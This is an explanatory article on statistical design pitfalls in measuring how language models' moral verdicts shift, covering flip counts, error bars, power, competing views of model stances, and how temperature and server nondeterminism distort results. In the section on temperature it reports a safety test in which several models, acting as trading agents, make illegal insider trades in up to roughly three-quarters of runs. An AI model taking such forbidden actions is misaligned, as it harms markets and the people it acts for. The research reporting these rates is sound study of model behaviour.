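# Statistical design pitfalls in measuring shifts in language-model moral verdicts

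## How a shift in a moral verdict is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue the text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them what would be right or wrong to do. Researchers want to know whether the answers depend on the morally relevant facts. They usually test this by giving the model a short case, giving it the same case again with one fact added or removed, and comparing the answers. The model's answer about what is right, permitted or blameworthy is its *verdict*, and the fact added or removed is a *consideration*.

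An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham describes a paper in *Nature* in which Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others argue that plausible answers do not prove moral competence, and that public trust also depends on how and why a model responds as it does. The with-and-without experiment partly tests why a model gives a particular verdict. If removing a fact does not change the verdict, the verdict probably did not rest on that fact, or another fact in the case was already enough.

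### The billing case

In an invented example, a manager discovers that the firm overcharged a client two years ago. The client has not noticed, and the question is whether the manager should tell them. A second version of the case adds one sentence saying that the client is in financial hardship. An investigator sends each version to the model 100 times. Each request is called a *run* and includes nothing from the others. The model's verdict is "the manager should tell" in 60 runs of the first version and 75 runs of the second.

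A gap of that size is realistic. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) ran this kind of experiment on 22 models with 302 short dilemmas, each pitting a moral rule against a reason to break it. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The added sentence might describe the further deaths that the killing would prevent or the hostages' screams, or it might make the hostages the reader's own family. They collected 60 answers to each version. For most models, the added sentence made the rule-breaking choice 5 to 15 percentage points more likely, on average over the dilemmas.

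The design also works in reverse, by removing a detail from a scenario. Each scenario in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) contains a sentence that gives the character an incentive to do wrong, and a second version replaces that sentence with mundane filler and keeps the same options. Simply deleting the sentence would have shortened the scenario as well as removing the incentive.

### Why one run is not enough

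A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the billing prompt asks for a yes or a no, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.4. Each run is then like a toss of a weighted coin, and the investigator learns about as much from a single recorded verdict as from a single toss.

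Longer replies complicate this a little, because many different strings can express the same verdict. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) defines the probability of a choice as the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Nobody can list all those strings, and several companies do not let outsiders see the token probabilities. So Scherrer and colleagues sampled replies, sorted each one by the action it favoured, and counted them. Most later work does something similar. The counts estimate the *verdict rate*, the probability that the model gives a stated verdict to a given prompt. In the billing case, the estimates are 60 per cent without the hardship and 75 per cent with it.

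Experiments on people cannot directly measure a shift in one person's verdict. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people cannot completely forget what they thought a moment ago, whereas a model can answer the same question afresh any number of times. When Sauter and Schirmer put 20 of their dilemmas to 132 people, they showed each person only one version of each dilemma and compared the shares of people who chose to break the rule. A human figure of 60 per cent therefore means that 60 people in 100 chose to break the rule, which describes disagreement between people. For a model, the same figure means that the same model chose to break the rule in 60 runs out of 100, which describes variation within a single respondent.

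### Shifts and flips

The *shift* is the change in verdict rate when the consideration is added or removed. In the billing case, it is 75 − 60 = 15 percentage points. When the model answers with a rating, the shift is the change in the average rating.

A *flip* is a change of category between two recorded verdicts, say from "tell" to "don't tell". Flips are easy to count and explain, and many studies report them, but they can be badly misleading. In the billing case, the probability of a "tell" verdict is 0.60 in the first version and 0.75 in the second, where the client falls into hardship. If we pair one run of each version, the verdict changes from "tell" to "don't tell" with probability 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, and from "don't tell" to "tell" with probability 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, so 45 per cent of pairs flip. Two runs of the *first* version differ with probability 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48, so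 the flip rate is higher when the case stays the same than when the hardship is added. The direction of the flips shows the shift, because 30 per cent of the pairs across versions move towards telling and 15 per cent move away, a difference of 15 percentage points.

Real models are often steadier than this invented one, but their verdicts on the same case still vary between runs. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", three times each. The models contradicted their own verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of the unchanged cases. After trivial edits to the text, such as a different time of day, verdicts flipped in 7.5 per cent of comparisons. Most of those flips look like ordinary variation between runs, but without the figure for unchanged cases they would look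 like evidence that trivial details sway moral verdicts.

One remedy is to compare majority verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer do this by counting a flip when the choice that the model makes more than half the time changes. This removes much of the randomness, but whether a shift counts as a flip then depends largely on how close to an even split the model started. In the billing case, the majority verdict is "tell" in both versions, so a shift of 15 points produces no flip, while a case that moves from 48 to 52 per cent flips on a shift of 4 points. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also report the share of cases in which the model starts within ten points of even, which was 17 per cent for the small models and 6.5 per cent for the largest. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 rarely started near even but still flipped often, so a flip in such models is much better evidence that the consideration affected the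 verdict.

### How far to trust 15 points

A second batch of 100 runs would not give exactly 60 and 75 again. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for tests of language models. For a rate *p* measured over *n* runs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 4.9 points for the first billing version and 4.3 for the second. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is √(4.9² + 4.3²) ≈ 6.5 points.

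A 95 per cent *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value. For the billing case, it runs from about 2 to 28 points. If many investigators repeated the experiment and calculated intervals this way, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true shift. The data from these 200 runs are therefore compatible with both a very small hardship effect and a very large one.

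If the hardship sentence made no difference, a gap of at least 15 points in either direction would still occur by chance in roughly 2 per cent of experiments of this size. That percentage is the p-value, and researchers by convention call a result *significant* when it is below 5 per cent. The p-value is not the probability that the hardship sentence makes no difference, and a significant shift is not necessarily large. Both misreadings are common even among people with advanced statistical training, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies.

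*Power* is the chance that an experiment will produce a significant result when a shift of a given size really exists. Here is how it grows with the number of runs, assuming true rates of 60 and 75 per cent.

| Runs per version | Standard error of the difference (points) | 95% interval around a measured shift of 15 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.6 | −14 to 44 | 18% |
| 40 | 10.3 | −5 to 35 | 31% |
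| 100 | 6.5 | 2 to 28 | 63% |
| 160 | 5.2 | 5 to 25 | 83% |
| 400 | 3.3 | 9 to 21 | over 99% |

With 100 runs per version, an investigator would miss a real 15-point shift more than a third of the time. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power, which here takes about 150 runs per version. Smaller shifts need far more runs because the number required grows with the inverse square of the shift. Detecting a move from 60 to 65 per cent in a single case with the same power takes nearly 1,500 runs per version. Sauter and Schirmer could detect average shifts of that size with only 60 runs per version because they averaged over 138 to 269 cases for each kind of consideration.

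Much published work on language models skips this step. Chandrahas (2026) writes in *evalci* that the dominant habit is to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better, although a model's accuracy can vary between runs by more than the reported gap. An easy safeguard is the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples from the same model under conditions where no true effect exists. In the billing case, that would mean comparing two batches of 100 runs of the first version. They would differ by ten points or more about one time in six, which should make an investigator more cautious about reporting a ten-point shift between versions.

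All these figures concern one case. Wang distinguishes noise between repeated answers to the same question from noise due to the choice of questions, and the 6.5 points cover only the first kind. Running the billing case another thousand times would not show whether hardship also shifts verdicts on unpaid wages or a broken lease.

### No answer key

Even if the 15-point shift in the billing case is real, no answer key shows whether the model was right to shift. Most tests of language models have one. Changing a number in an arithmetic problem changes the correct answer, so a changed reply is either right or wrong. In normative judgment, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva put it, "correctness" is undefined, so researchers cannot treat movement in the verdicts as mere error around a true value.

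The investigator has to argue that the change was warranted, because the experiment only measures how large it was. One argument is that silence does more harm to a client who badly needs the money, so hardship strengthens the case for telling. An opponent will reply that the firm owes the money however much the client has, and that a manager who would tell a poor client but not a rich one has misunderstood what a debt is. On that view, the verdict rate should be the same in both versions, and the 15-point difference is a fault.

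Because moral items have no answer key, some researchers use human judgment instead. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) makes small wording changes to 30 moral items that alter their meaning a good deal, then compares ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the purchase became food for their children, the average fell to −0.32, while the model's rating went from 3.7 to 3.81. The comparison is persuasive on this item because the reason for the human shift is so plain. But the human ratings also varied more on the revised item, and when people disagree, their average is a weak standard for judging a model in a less clear-cut case. The people in Sauter and Schirmer's survey shifted most, by 12 points, when the beneficiary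 was someone close to them. A survey can't settle whether a model *ought* to favour family in the same way, and Sauter and Schirmer call the desirability of such sensitivity an "open normative question".

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid relying on a moral standard as far as they can. In one of their scenarios, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises in five steps from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They count one choice as correct only in special versions of the case, where everyone with a stake wants that choice and those in authority permit it. In the ordinary version, they leave open whether the model should recommend the upgrade, but require that the verdict rate stay steady when only the wording changes, stay well away from 50 per cent, and not reverse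 direction as the price rises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest, while GPT-5.4 recommended it less often up to the fourth step and then more often at the fifth. Investigators need to assume much less to set these conditions than to write a full answer key, but they still have to argue that price matters morally in this case and that raising it should move the verdict in only one direction.

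### Manufactured and hidden sensitivity

Whether a model should respond to a consideration is a separate question from whether it does, and an experiment can get the second question wrong in two ways. It can show a response that the model does not have, which is called *manufactured sensitivity*, or miss a response that the model does have, which is called *hidden sensitivity*.

Chance alone can produce either error, as a false positive or a false negative. The design of the experiment can also produce them, and then more runs do not help. An investigator who counts flips between single runs of the billing case will find 45 per cent whether they compare 100 pairs or a million, and will report that the model is highly sensitive to hardship unless they also count flips between runs of the unchanged case. An investigator who records only the majority verdict will find "tell" with and without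 the hardship sentence, however large the sample, and conclude that hardship does not affect the model's verdicts. Even the 15-point shift could be partly an artefact, since the hardship sentence also makes the case longer. Measuring how much of the shift is due to the hardship requires a comparison with a morally irrelevant sentence of similar length.

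## Three views of what an unstable verdict shows

A morally irrelevant sentence may also change the verdict, and so may the order in which the question lists the options. Suppose the invented model in the billing case answers "tell" in 90 per cent of runs when the prompt lists that option first, and in 30 per cent when it comes second. The average over the two orders is still 60 per cent. That could be the model's real leaning, with the pull towards the first option averaged out, or it could be the midpoint between two numbers that reflect no leaning.

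On the *stance view*, the model has an underlying leaning on the case that doesn't depend on how the question is asked, and a good experiment can recover it. On the *no-stance view*, there may be no such leaning, and the instability is itself the finding. On the *protocol view*, the model and the protocol (the instructions, the answer format and everything else about how the investigator asks) together produce the verdict, so investigators should measure it under a protocol that matches how people use the model. Hardly anyone holds one of these views without reservation.

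### The stance view

Scherrer and colleagues gave an early statement of the stance view in 2023. They defined a model's "beliefs" by the probabilities of its choices, because researchers dispute whether language models have any agency. For their survey, MoralChoice, they gave 28 models short scenarios with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. In the other 680 neither action was clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. (The paper's list of contributions gives the total as 1,767 instead of 1,367, apparently by mistake.) They asked about each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the actions in both orders, and sampled each form five or ten times.

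Their measures separate two reasons why a model's verdicts might vary. Let *pₖ* be the rate of "tell" under question form *k*, and *wₖ* the weight the investigator gives that form. The uncertainty of a rate *p* is its entropy, *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the verdict never varies and 1 when the two verdicts are equally likely. The distance between the rate under one form and the average rate *p̄* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*pₖ* ‖ *p̄*) = *pₖ* log₂(*pₖ*/*p̄*) + (1 − *pₖ*) log₂((1 − *pₖ*)/(1 − *p̄*)). The last two columns show these measures for two versions of the billing model, with equal weights.

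| Measure | Formula | 60% in both orders | 90% in one order, 30% in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice probability | *p̄* = Σ *wₖpₖ* | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Total uncertainty | *H*(*p̄*) | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Uncertainty within a form | average of *H*(*pₖ*) | 0.971 | 0.675 |
| Consistency across forms | 1 − average of KL(*pₖ* ‖ *p̄*) | 1.000 | 0.704 |

With equal weights, the total uncertainty equals the uncertainty within forms plus the inconsistency between them (0.971 = 0.675 + 0.296). Scherrer and colleagues used this decomposition to explain why some small models seemed undecided even about the obvious scenarios. Three OpenAI models were fairly certain within each form, but their answers changed from one form to the next. The small models from Google and BigScience were more consistent across forms but uncertain within them. The averaged choice probability alone would not have distinguished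 the two groups.

The measures are less reliable for showing that a model holds a stance. Scherrer and colleagues set the threshold for consistency at 0.6 and the threshold for certainty at an entropy of 0.7. A model that answered every case as in the last column would meet both thresholds, even though its majority verdict reverses with the order of the options. They also entered a probability of 0.5 wherever a model gave no usable answer to a form, which makes a refusal look like indecision.

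The scenarios with no obvious answer provide better evidence for the stance view. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 tended toward the same answers on many of them, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Wording effects alone are unlikely to produce such similar answers in four models from three companies. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences caused the similarity.

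In the strongest current defence, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) accepts that the answer format can distort verdicts enormously but argues that a model's stance is still measurable. Three ways of asking about the same dilemmas gave similar results: ratings of how acceptable each action is; forced choices among listed answers, balanced to cancel the pull of particular words and positions; and free-text replies, in which the model states its decision in its own words and a second model sorts the replies. The free-text results had a median correlation of 0.87 with each of the other two. The ratings also largely agreed across scales and wordings. Because each run is separate, the model cannot coordinate its ratings, so Huang concludes that their agreement "must come from a stable underlying disposition".

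This is a good argument against the idea that verdicts depend only on format. It is less useful for determining whether a model responds to moral reasons. The dilemmas run from cases where the model firmly favours the greater good to cases where it firmly favours the rule, and even rough measures will rank cases that far apart in the same order. Adding one fact to a dilemma usually shifts the verdict by much less than the gap between those cases. Huang kept the story text fixed and states that the results concern sensitivity to form, not content. The dilemmas are also well known, so the models may have learned a standard answer to each in training.

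Defenders of the stance view concede much to the protocol view. Huang accepts the lesson from survey research that an answer depends on both the respondent and the questionnaire, and counts the model version, the request settings and even the date as part of what the experiment measured. Scherrer and colleagues concede that their average depends on the weights *wₖ*, which the investigator must choose.

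### The no-stance view

The case for the no-stance view rests on the fact that trivial changes can move a verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many choices. They argue that a model that consistently prefers some values over others should not vary like this, least of all because of formatting. People's values, they say, reflect deeply held beliefs that a new label would barely affect.

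A model might also fail because it does not understand the task. Oh and Demberg checked this by asking models to choose between killing pedestrians and sparing them, with no competing consideration. With the original labels, the largest model they tested this way, Llama 3.1 70B, spared the pedestrians more than 99 per cent of the time. It could follow the instructions, so they attribute its trouble with the dilemmas to a failure to represent moral values or to weigh them together. They conclude that earlier researchers had read moral values into results that were partly labelling artefacts.

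Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, make a similar argument about cultural values. GPT-4o appeared to rank human lives by country when it had to favour one side, but it chose "no preference" every time that option was available. They call such outputs "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", meaning that the way the question is asked largely produces the apparent preference.

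A defender of the stance view can accept nearly all of this evidence. Someone who likes tea and coffee equally will take whichever is nearer, but still has an attitude to hot drinks. GPT-4o answered "no preference" every time, which is about as stable as an answer can be and looks like a stance in favour of equality. Huang found that format effects were largest on the dilemmas where the model was close to a tie and vanished where it leaned strongly one way. A model with weak leanings on hard dilemmas would therefore do well on the clear cases and badly on the relabelled dilemmas, which is the pattern Oh and Demberg report.

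Adding a relevant fact to the case is a better test than changing a label. If the model is only close to a tie, a weighty enough fact should settle the verdict under any labels. If the verdict still depends on the labels, that is strong evidence against the stance view.

The sceptics also qualify their view. Oh and Demberg found that larger models were more consistent, and they recommend balancing the order of the options, which makes most sense if there is an underlying verdict to recover. Khan and colleagues say they have not shown that evaluations of cultural values are fundamentally invalid, and they accept that stable preferences may exist in particular circumstances.

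### Error around a policy, or no policy

Libert and colleagues consider two hypotheses about whether a model has a coherent policy, meaning a mapping from situations to verdicts that changes only when something morally relevant changes. Under the first, such a policy exists but is latent, so investigators see only its effects, and the surface wording adds error. Competing objectives, training that generalizes poorly to new situations and limited moral reasoning could all contribute to the error. Under the second, there is no latent policy. A model predicts each token from the exact text before it, so the wording helps determine the verdict from the start, and the incoherent pattern of verdicts is the policy. They leave the question open, writing that both hypotheses are compatible with their results, in which paraphrasing alone moved a verdict rate by up to 99 percentage points.

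Both fit because any set of verdict rates consists of an average and deviations from it. The billing model's 90 and 30, for example, have an average of 60 and deviations of +30 and −30. Even six random numbers have an average, so an investigator who averages over question forms will always get what looks like an estimate of a stance, whether or not the model has one. A more informative test is whether the average from one set of forms predicts the verdict rate under forms the investigator has not yet tried.

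The two hypotheses imply different fixes. If a latent policy exists, Libert and colleagues suggest training the model to ignore rewordings, or to defer consistently where it now picks at nearly even odds. If none exists, they argue, training on outputs is insufficient in principle, and developers have to rely on guardrails, governance and limits on where they deploy the model. The claim that training is insufficient in principle seems too strong, because training that made verdicts consistent across wordings would give the model a coherent policy even if it had none before.

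### The protocol view

Under both hypotheses, the form of the question should be discounted, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva see it as part of what produces the verdict. They describe moral judgments as "co-produced by narrative form and task scaffolding", where scaffolding means the labels, the order of the task and the instructions. Changing the instructions flipped more of their models' verdicts than rewriting the story did on average. Among the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, more than four in five cleared the narrator.

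An effect with such a steady direction is hard to dismiss as noise, and it matters to users. Someone who describes the same quarrel to two apps built on the same model may read in one that they behaved badly and in the other that they did nothing wrong. An average of the two verdicts would not describe either app, so Van Nuenen and Sachdeva want investigators to vary the protocol deliberately and report the results for each version.

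Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argue that forcing a model to pick a side when it would otherwise decline does not justify conclusions about the model. People worry about language models' opinions because millions of users ask the models for help with writing and decisions, yet users seldom give them multiple-choice surveys. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that match likely use, extensive robustness checks, and *local* rather than *global* claims. For example, "this model cares about hardship" is a global claim, while a local claim would be that mentioning hardship makes this model 15 percentage points more likely, in free-text advice about overcharged clients, to recommend telling them.

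The protocol view also changes how the average in the table above should be calculated. Scherrer and colleagues weighted their six forms equally, because it is hard to model how a typical user would ask. Equal weights make sense on the stance view because they cancel the effect of order, but on the protocol view the weights should reflect how often users ask in each form. If four users in five mention the option of telling the client first, the billing model's rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent. If one in five does, the rate is 42 per cent, and the majority verdict becomes "don't tell".

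A test that matches real use may need forced choices rather than free text. Huang points out that models already screen content and grade other models' work, where a pass or a fail may be the whole output. Under the protocol view, those systems should be tested with the kind of forced choice that Röttger and colleagues distrust in a test of a chat assistant. A drawback of this view is that a strictly local result does not carry over to other interfaces, so every new product needs its own experiment, and none of those experiments shows why the results differ.

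These researchers treat verdicts as only partly dependent on protocol. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute some of the instability to moral ambiguity in the cases, which assumes that the models respond to something in the case. Röttger and colleagues place models between a single stable persona and a mixture of many possible characters. On some political propositions, the models they tested gave the same opinion however they were asked, while on others the answers resembled draws from a wide range of opinions. They thought it plausible that better training would make later models more stable. Huang's 2026 results are discouraging on this point, because all 23 model configurations still showed at least one effect of answer format, and the newest models were not the least affected.

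### What each view predicts

Suppose an investigator measures how much the client's hardship shifts a model's verdict, using two wordings each of a yes-or-no question, a choice between A and B, and a request for free-text advice. The table gives invented shifts in percentage points, and every row averages 15.

| Pattern expected on | Yes/no, wording 1 | Yes/no, wording 2 | A/B, wording 1 | A/B, wording 2 | Advice, wording 1 | Advice, wording 2 |
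|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance view | 14 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| No-stance view | 45 | −10 | −20 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Protocol view | 26 | 24 | 21 | 19 | 1 | −1 |

If the model has a stance and hardship moves it, the shift should appear in every format and carry over to new wordings. If the model has no stance, a new wording can change the size or even the sign of the shift, and the average of 15 points does not predict the shift under a seventh wording. On the protocol view, the shift depends on the format but is repeatable within it. The model in the last row responds to hardship when it has to pass judgment but not when it gives advice, so the 15-point average would describe neither behaviour well.

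Real data will be harder to interpret than these rows. With 100 runs per version, each shift has a standard error of around 6 or 7 points, so the measured shifts would vary across a row even if the model's stance were perfectly steady. Saturation can also make shifts unequal. If the model already answers "tell" 97 per cent of the time in one format, the hardship sentence can add at most 3 points there, however far it moves the stance. Unequal shifts are therefore not enough to refute the stance view, but repeated reversals of sign would be hard to reconcile with it.

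The views also lead to different answers to practical questions about design:

- Is disagreement between repeated runs noise around a stance, or part of the answer, given that a user normally sees only one run?
- Does a forced choice bring out a leaning that a hedged reply conceals, or does it create one?
- Are graded responses, such as ratings from 0 to 100, closer to the stance than yes-or-no answers, or just another protocol with results of its own?
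- Is free text the best source of verdicts because people use models that way, or does sorting the replies into categories add too much error?
- Which rewordings leave the moral content alone, so that any movement counts against the model, and which change something that it may reasonably take into account?
- Should the investigator treat question forms as a sample from all the ways of asking, which makes the runs of one form a cluster, or as a fixed set that is of interest in itself?
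- Should each consideration have one test of its average shift, or a separate test for every protocol, with more chances of a false finding?

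## Is disagreement between repeated runs noise or part of the answer?

In the billing case, the model's verdict is "tell" in 60 of 100 runs and "don't tell" in the other 40. An investigator can try to remove this disagreement by setting the temperature to 0. The software then always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so in theory every run gives the same verdict and a single run is enough. Or the investigator can keep the temperature users have and report the 60–40 split as the result.

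### The case for each setting

The main argument for temperature 0 is reproducibility. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes it as standard practice in academic papers, used so that other researchers can repeat the experiment. On the stance view, if the model leans towards telling, the 40 contrary runs come from sampling, so temperature 0 has the further advantage of showing the leaning without them.

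The argument for sampling is that it reflects what users see. A manager who asks the billing question gets one run, which has a 40 per cent chance of advising them not to tell, and a verdict recorded at temperature 0 hides that chance. Libert and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 0.7 to mimic a realistic deployment, and they treat disagreement between runs as a failing in itself. For a verdict rate *p*, their measure of decisiveness is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when the verdict never varies and 0 when the two verdicts are equally likely. The billing model scores 0.04. In their scenario about a financial firm's onboarding agent, where a customer asks what happens to their data, six of nine models scored below 0.20, which corresponds to a verdict rate between roughly 28 and 72 per cent. Two customers with the same question would often get opposite treatment, which is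 hard to dismiss as measurement error.

### What temperature does to a one-word verdict

Before each draw, the model computes a score for every possible token. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the usual formula: the probability of a token with score *y* is exp(*y*/*T*), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that only "Yes" and "No" are in play, and let *d* be the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No". The probability of "Yes" is then

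*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)).

At *T* = 1, *d* is the log-odds of "Yes", the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The billing model's 60 per cent corresponds to *d* = 0.41 and its 75 per cent to *d* = 1.10, so the hardship sentence adds about 0.7. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which turns 60 and 75 per cent into 69 and 90. At temperature 0, both versions give "tell" every time. The hardship sentence therefore produces a shift of 15 points, 21 points or zero, depending on the temperature, even though its effect on the model's scores is the same.

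The problem is clearer in two more hypothetical cases, one where a consideration barely moves a model that is close to a tie, and another where a weighty consideration moves a model that began with a firm verdict.

| Temperature | Rate as *d* falls from 0.2 to −0.2 | Shift (points) | Rate as *d* falls from 3 to 0.5 | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% to 0% | 100 | 100% to 100% | 0 |
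| 0.2 | 73% to 27% | 46 | 100% to 92% | 8 |
| 0.7 | 57% to 43% | 14 | 99% to 67% | 32 |
| 1 | 55% to 45% | 10 | 95% to 62% | 33 |

At temperature 0, the weak consideration seems decisive (manufactured sensitivity) and the strong one seems irrelevant (hidden sensitivity). A single run at temperature 0 gives the same information as the majority verdict over many runs at temperature 1, which is the side of the tie the model is on. Neither shows how far the model is from the tie. A run at temperature 0 is therefore a poor way to measure how much a reason weighs, though it is fine for predicting a content filter that itself runs at 0.

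With one-word answers, a researcher who knows the temperature can undo its effect by computing *d* = *T* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Huang tested the formula on two open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them and read their token scores. The temperature that best matched the sampled verdicts to the scores was 1.00 for Nemotron and 0.90 for Qwen, and the actual setting was 1.

The same work contains the best evidence that disagreement between runs does not come only from sampling. Huang estimated how abruptly each model switches from one verdict to the other as its stance, measured separately from ratings, passes the point where the two verdicts are tied. Every model ran at temperature 1, yet the width of that transition ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 on the stance scale, so some models waver over a wide band of cases and others over almost none. When the two open-weight models reasoned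 before answering, the width roughly halved.

### Reasoning before the answer

The formula describes one draw. A model that reasons first may write thousands of tokens before its verdict, and temperature affects every one of them. The verdict rate becomes a sum over all the reasoning texts *r* that the model might write:

*p*(*T*) = Σ *P*(*r* at temperature *T*) × *P*("tell" given *r*, at temperature *T*).

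Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the last factor is usually close to 0 or 1. The verdict rate is then the share of reasoning texts that end in "tell", and no single *d* predicts how that share varies with temperature.

Suppose the billing model opens its reasoning with the firm's legal position in 40 per cent of runs, with honesty in 30 per cent and with the client's trust in 30 per cent. The legal opening always leads to "don't tell" and the other two always lead to "tell". At temperature 1, the rate of "tell" is 60 per cent. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely opening, the legal one, and the rate is zero. Lowering the temperature therefore reverses the majority verdict here, whereas for a one-word answer it can never move the rate across 50 per cent.

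Libert and colleagues measured the effect of temperature in a published scenario where a model acting as a trading agent can trade illegally on inside information. They ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3 per cent of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3 per cent at 0.6, and the rate declined after that. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7 per cent to about 30 per cent, and more than half of that rise came below 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 traded illegally in 59 to 76 per cent of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never did.

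In a safety test, DeepSeek would break the law 5.3 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and about half the time at 0.6. This gap of 48 points is more than three times the hardship shift in the billing case. It also weakens the argument from reproducibility, because another laboratory could reproduce the 5.3 per cent figure and still be badly wrong about an agent deployed at 0.6.

Averages over many questions can be much steadier than individual answers. On *HalluHard* (2026), a test of how often models make things up in conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0 at temperature 0 and 59.6 at temperature 1. Individual answers may still have changed in both directions, with the changes cancelling out in the average. An experiment on one moral case has no other cases to offset a change in the verdict.

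### Which models let users choose

Investigators can no longer choose the temperature for many leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2, which always has reasoning on.

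Slightly older models differ in which temperature settings they accept. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) requested temperature 0 on every call. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 returned an error each time. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 also rejected temperature 0 in the tests for *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026). Google lets users change the temperature on Gemini 3, but *HalluHard* quotes Google's advice to keep it at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

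*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reached OpenAI's reasoning models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers. OpenAI's own interface returns an error if a request to one of these models sets a temperature, but the gateway accepted the request and silently dropped the setting. A paper can therefore report "temperature 0" in good faith for a model that ran at its default. The models that don't support the setting include every GPT-5 variant, so GPT-5's flat line in the insider-trading experiment may come from eleven batches run at the same temperature.

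If a model no longer accepts temperature 0, investigators have to sample at the provider's setting and account for disagreement between runs. For models that still accept it, the reproducibility argument for using temperature 0 depends on whether that setting makes the output repeat.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a model's answers repeatable. At that setting, DeepSeek made illegal trades in 16 of 300 identical requests (5.3 per cent), where a deterministic system would have made either none or 300. Libert and colleagues also repeated batches of 300 runs six times and found that the rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, no less at temperature 0 than at higher settings. Ordinary sampling would produce variation of about that size at a rate near 50 per cent, but there should have been none at temperature 0.

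Repeated runs disagree partly because computers round after each step of a sum, so the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped. If a machine keeps three significant figures, then 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right and to 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation in the same grouping rounds the same way every time. Drawing on work at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the paper explains that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and that the size of the batch can change how the software groups its sums. The batch can differ from run to run even when the investigator sends the same request.

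A server can also change a model's output by reusing stored calculations from earlier requests that began with the same text, as most servers do to save money. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tasks in which a model uses software tools over several turns. It ran requests one at a time, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, and varied only whether the server reused calculations. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token in all ten configurations. Turning reuse on changed the path taken by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in 37.4 per cent of tasks, and in 82.5 per cent when the server held the model's parameters in a compressed four-bit form. These tasks took about ten requests each, so small differences had far more chance to grow than they would in a one-word verdict. But the two versions of a moral case usually open with the same text, so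 the version sent first can affect what the server has stored when the second arrives.

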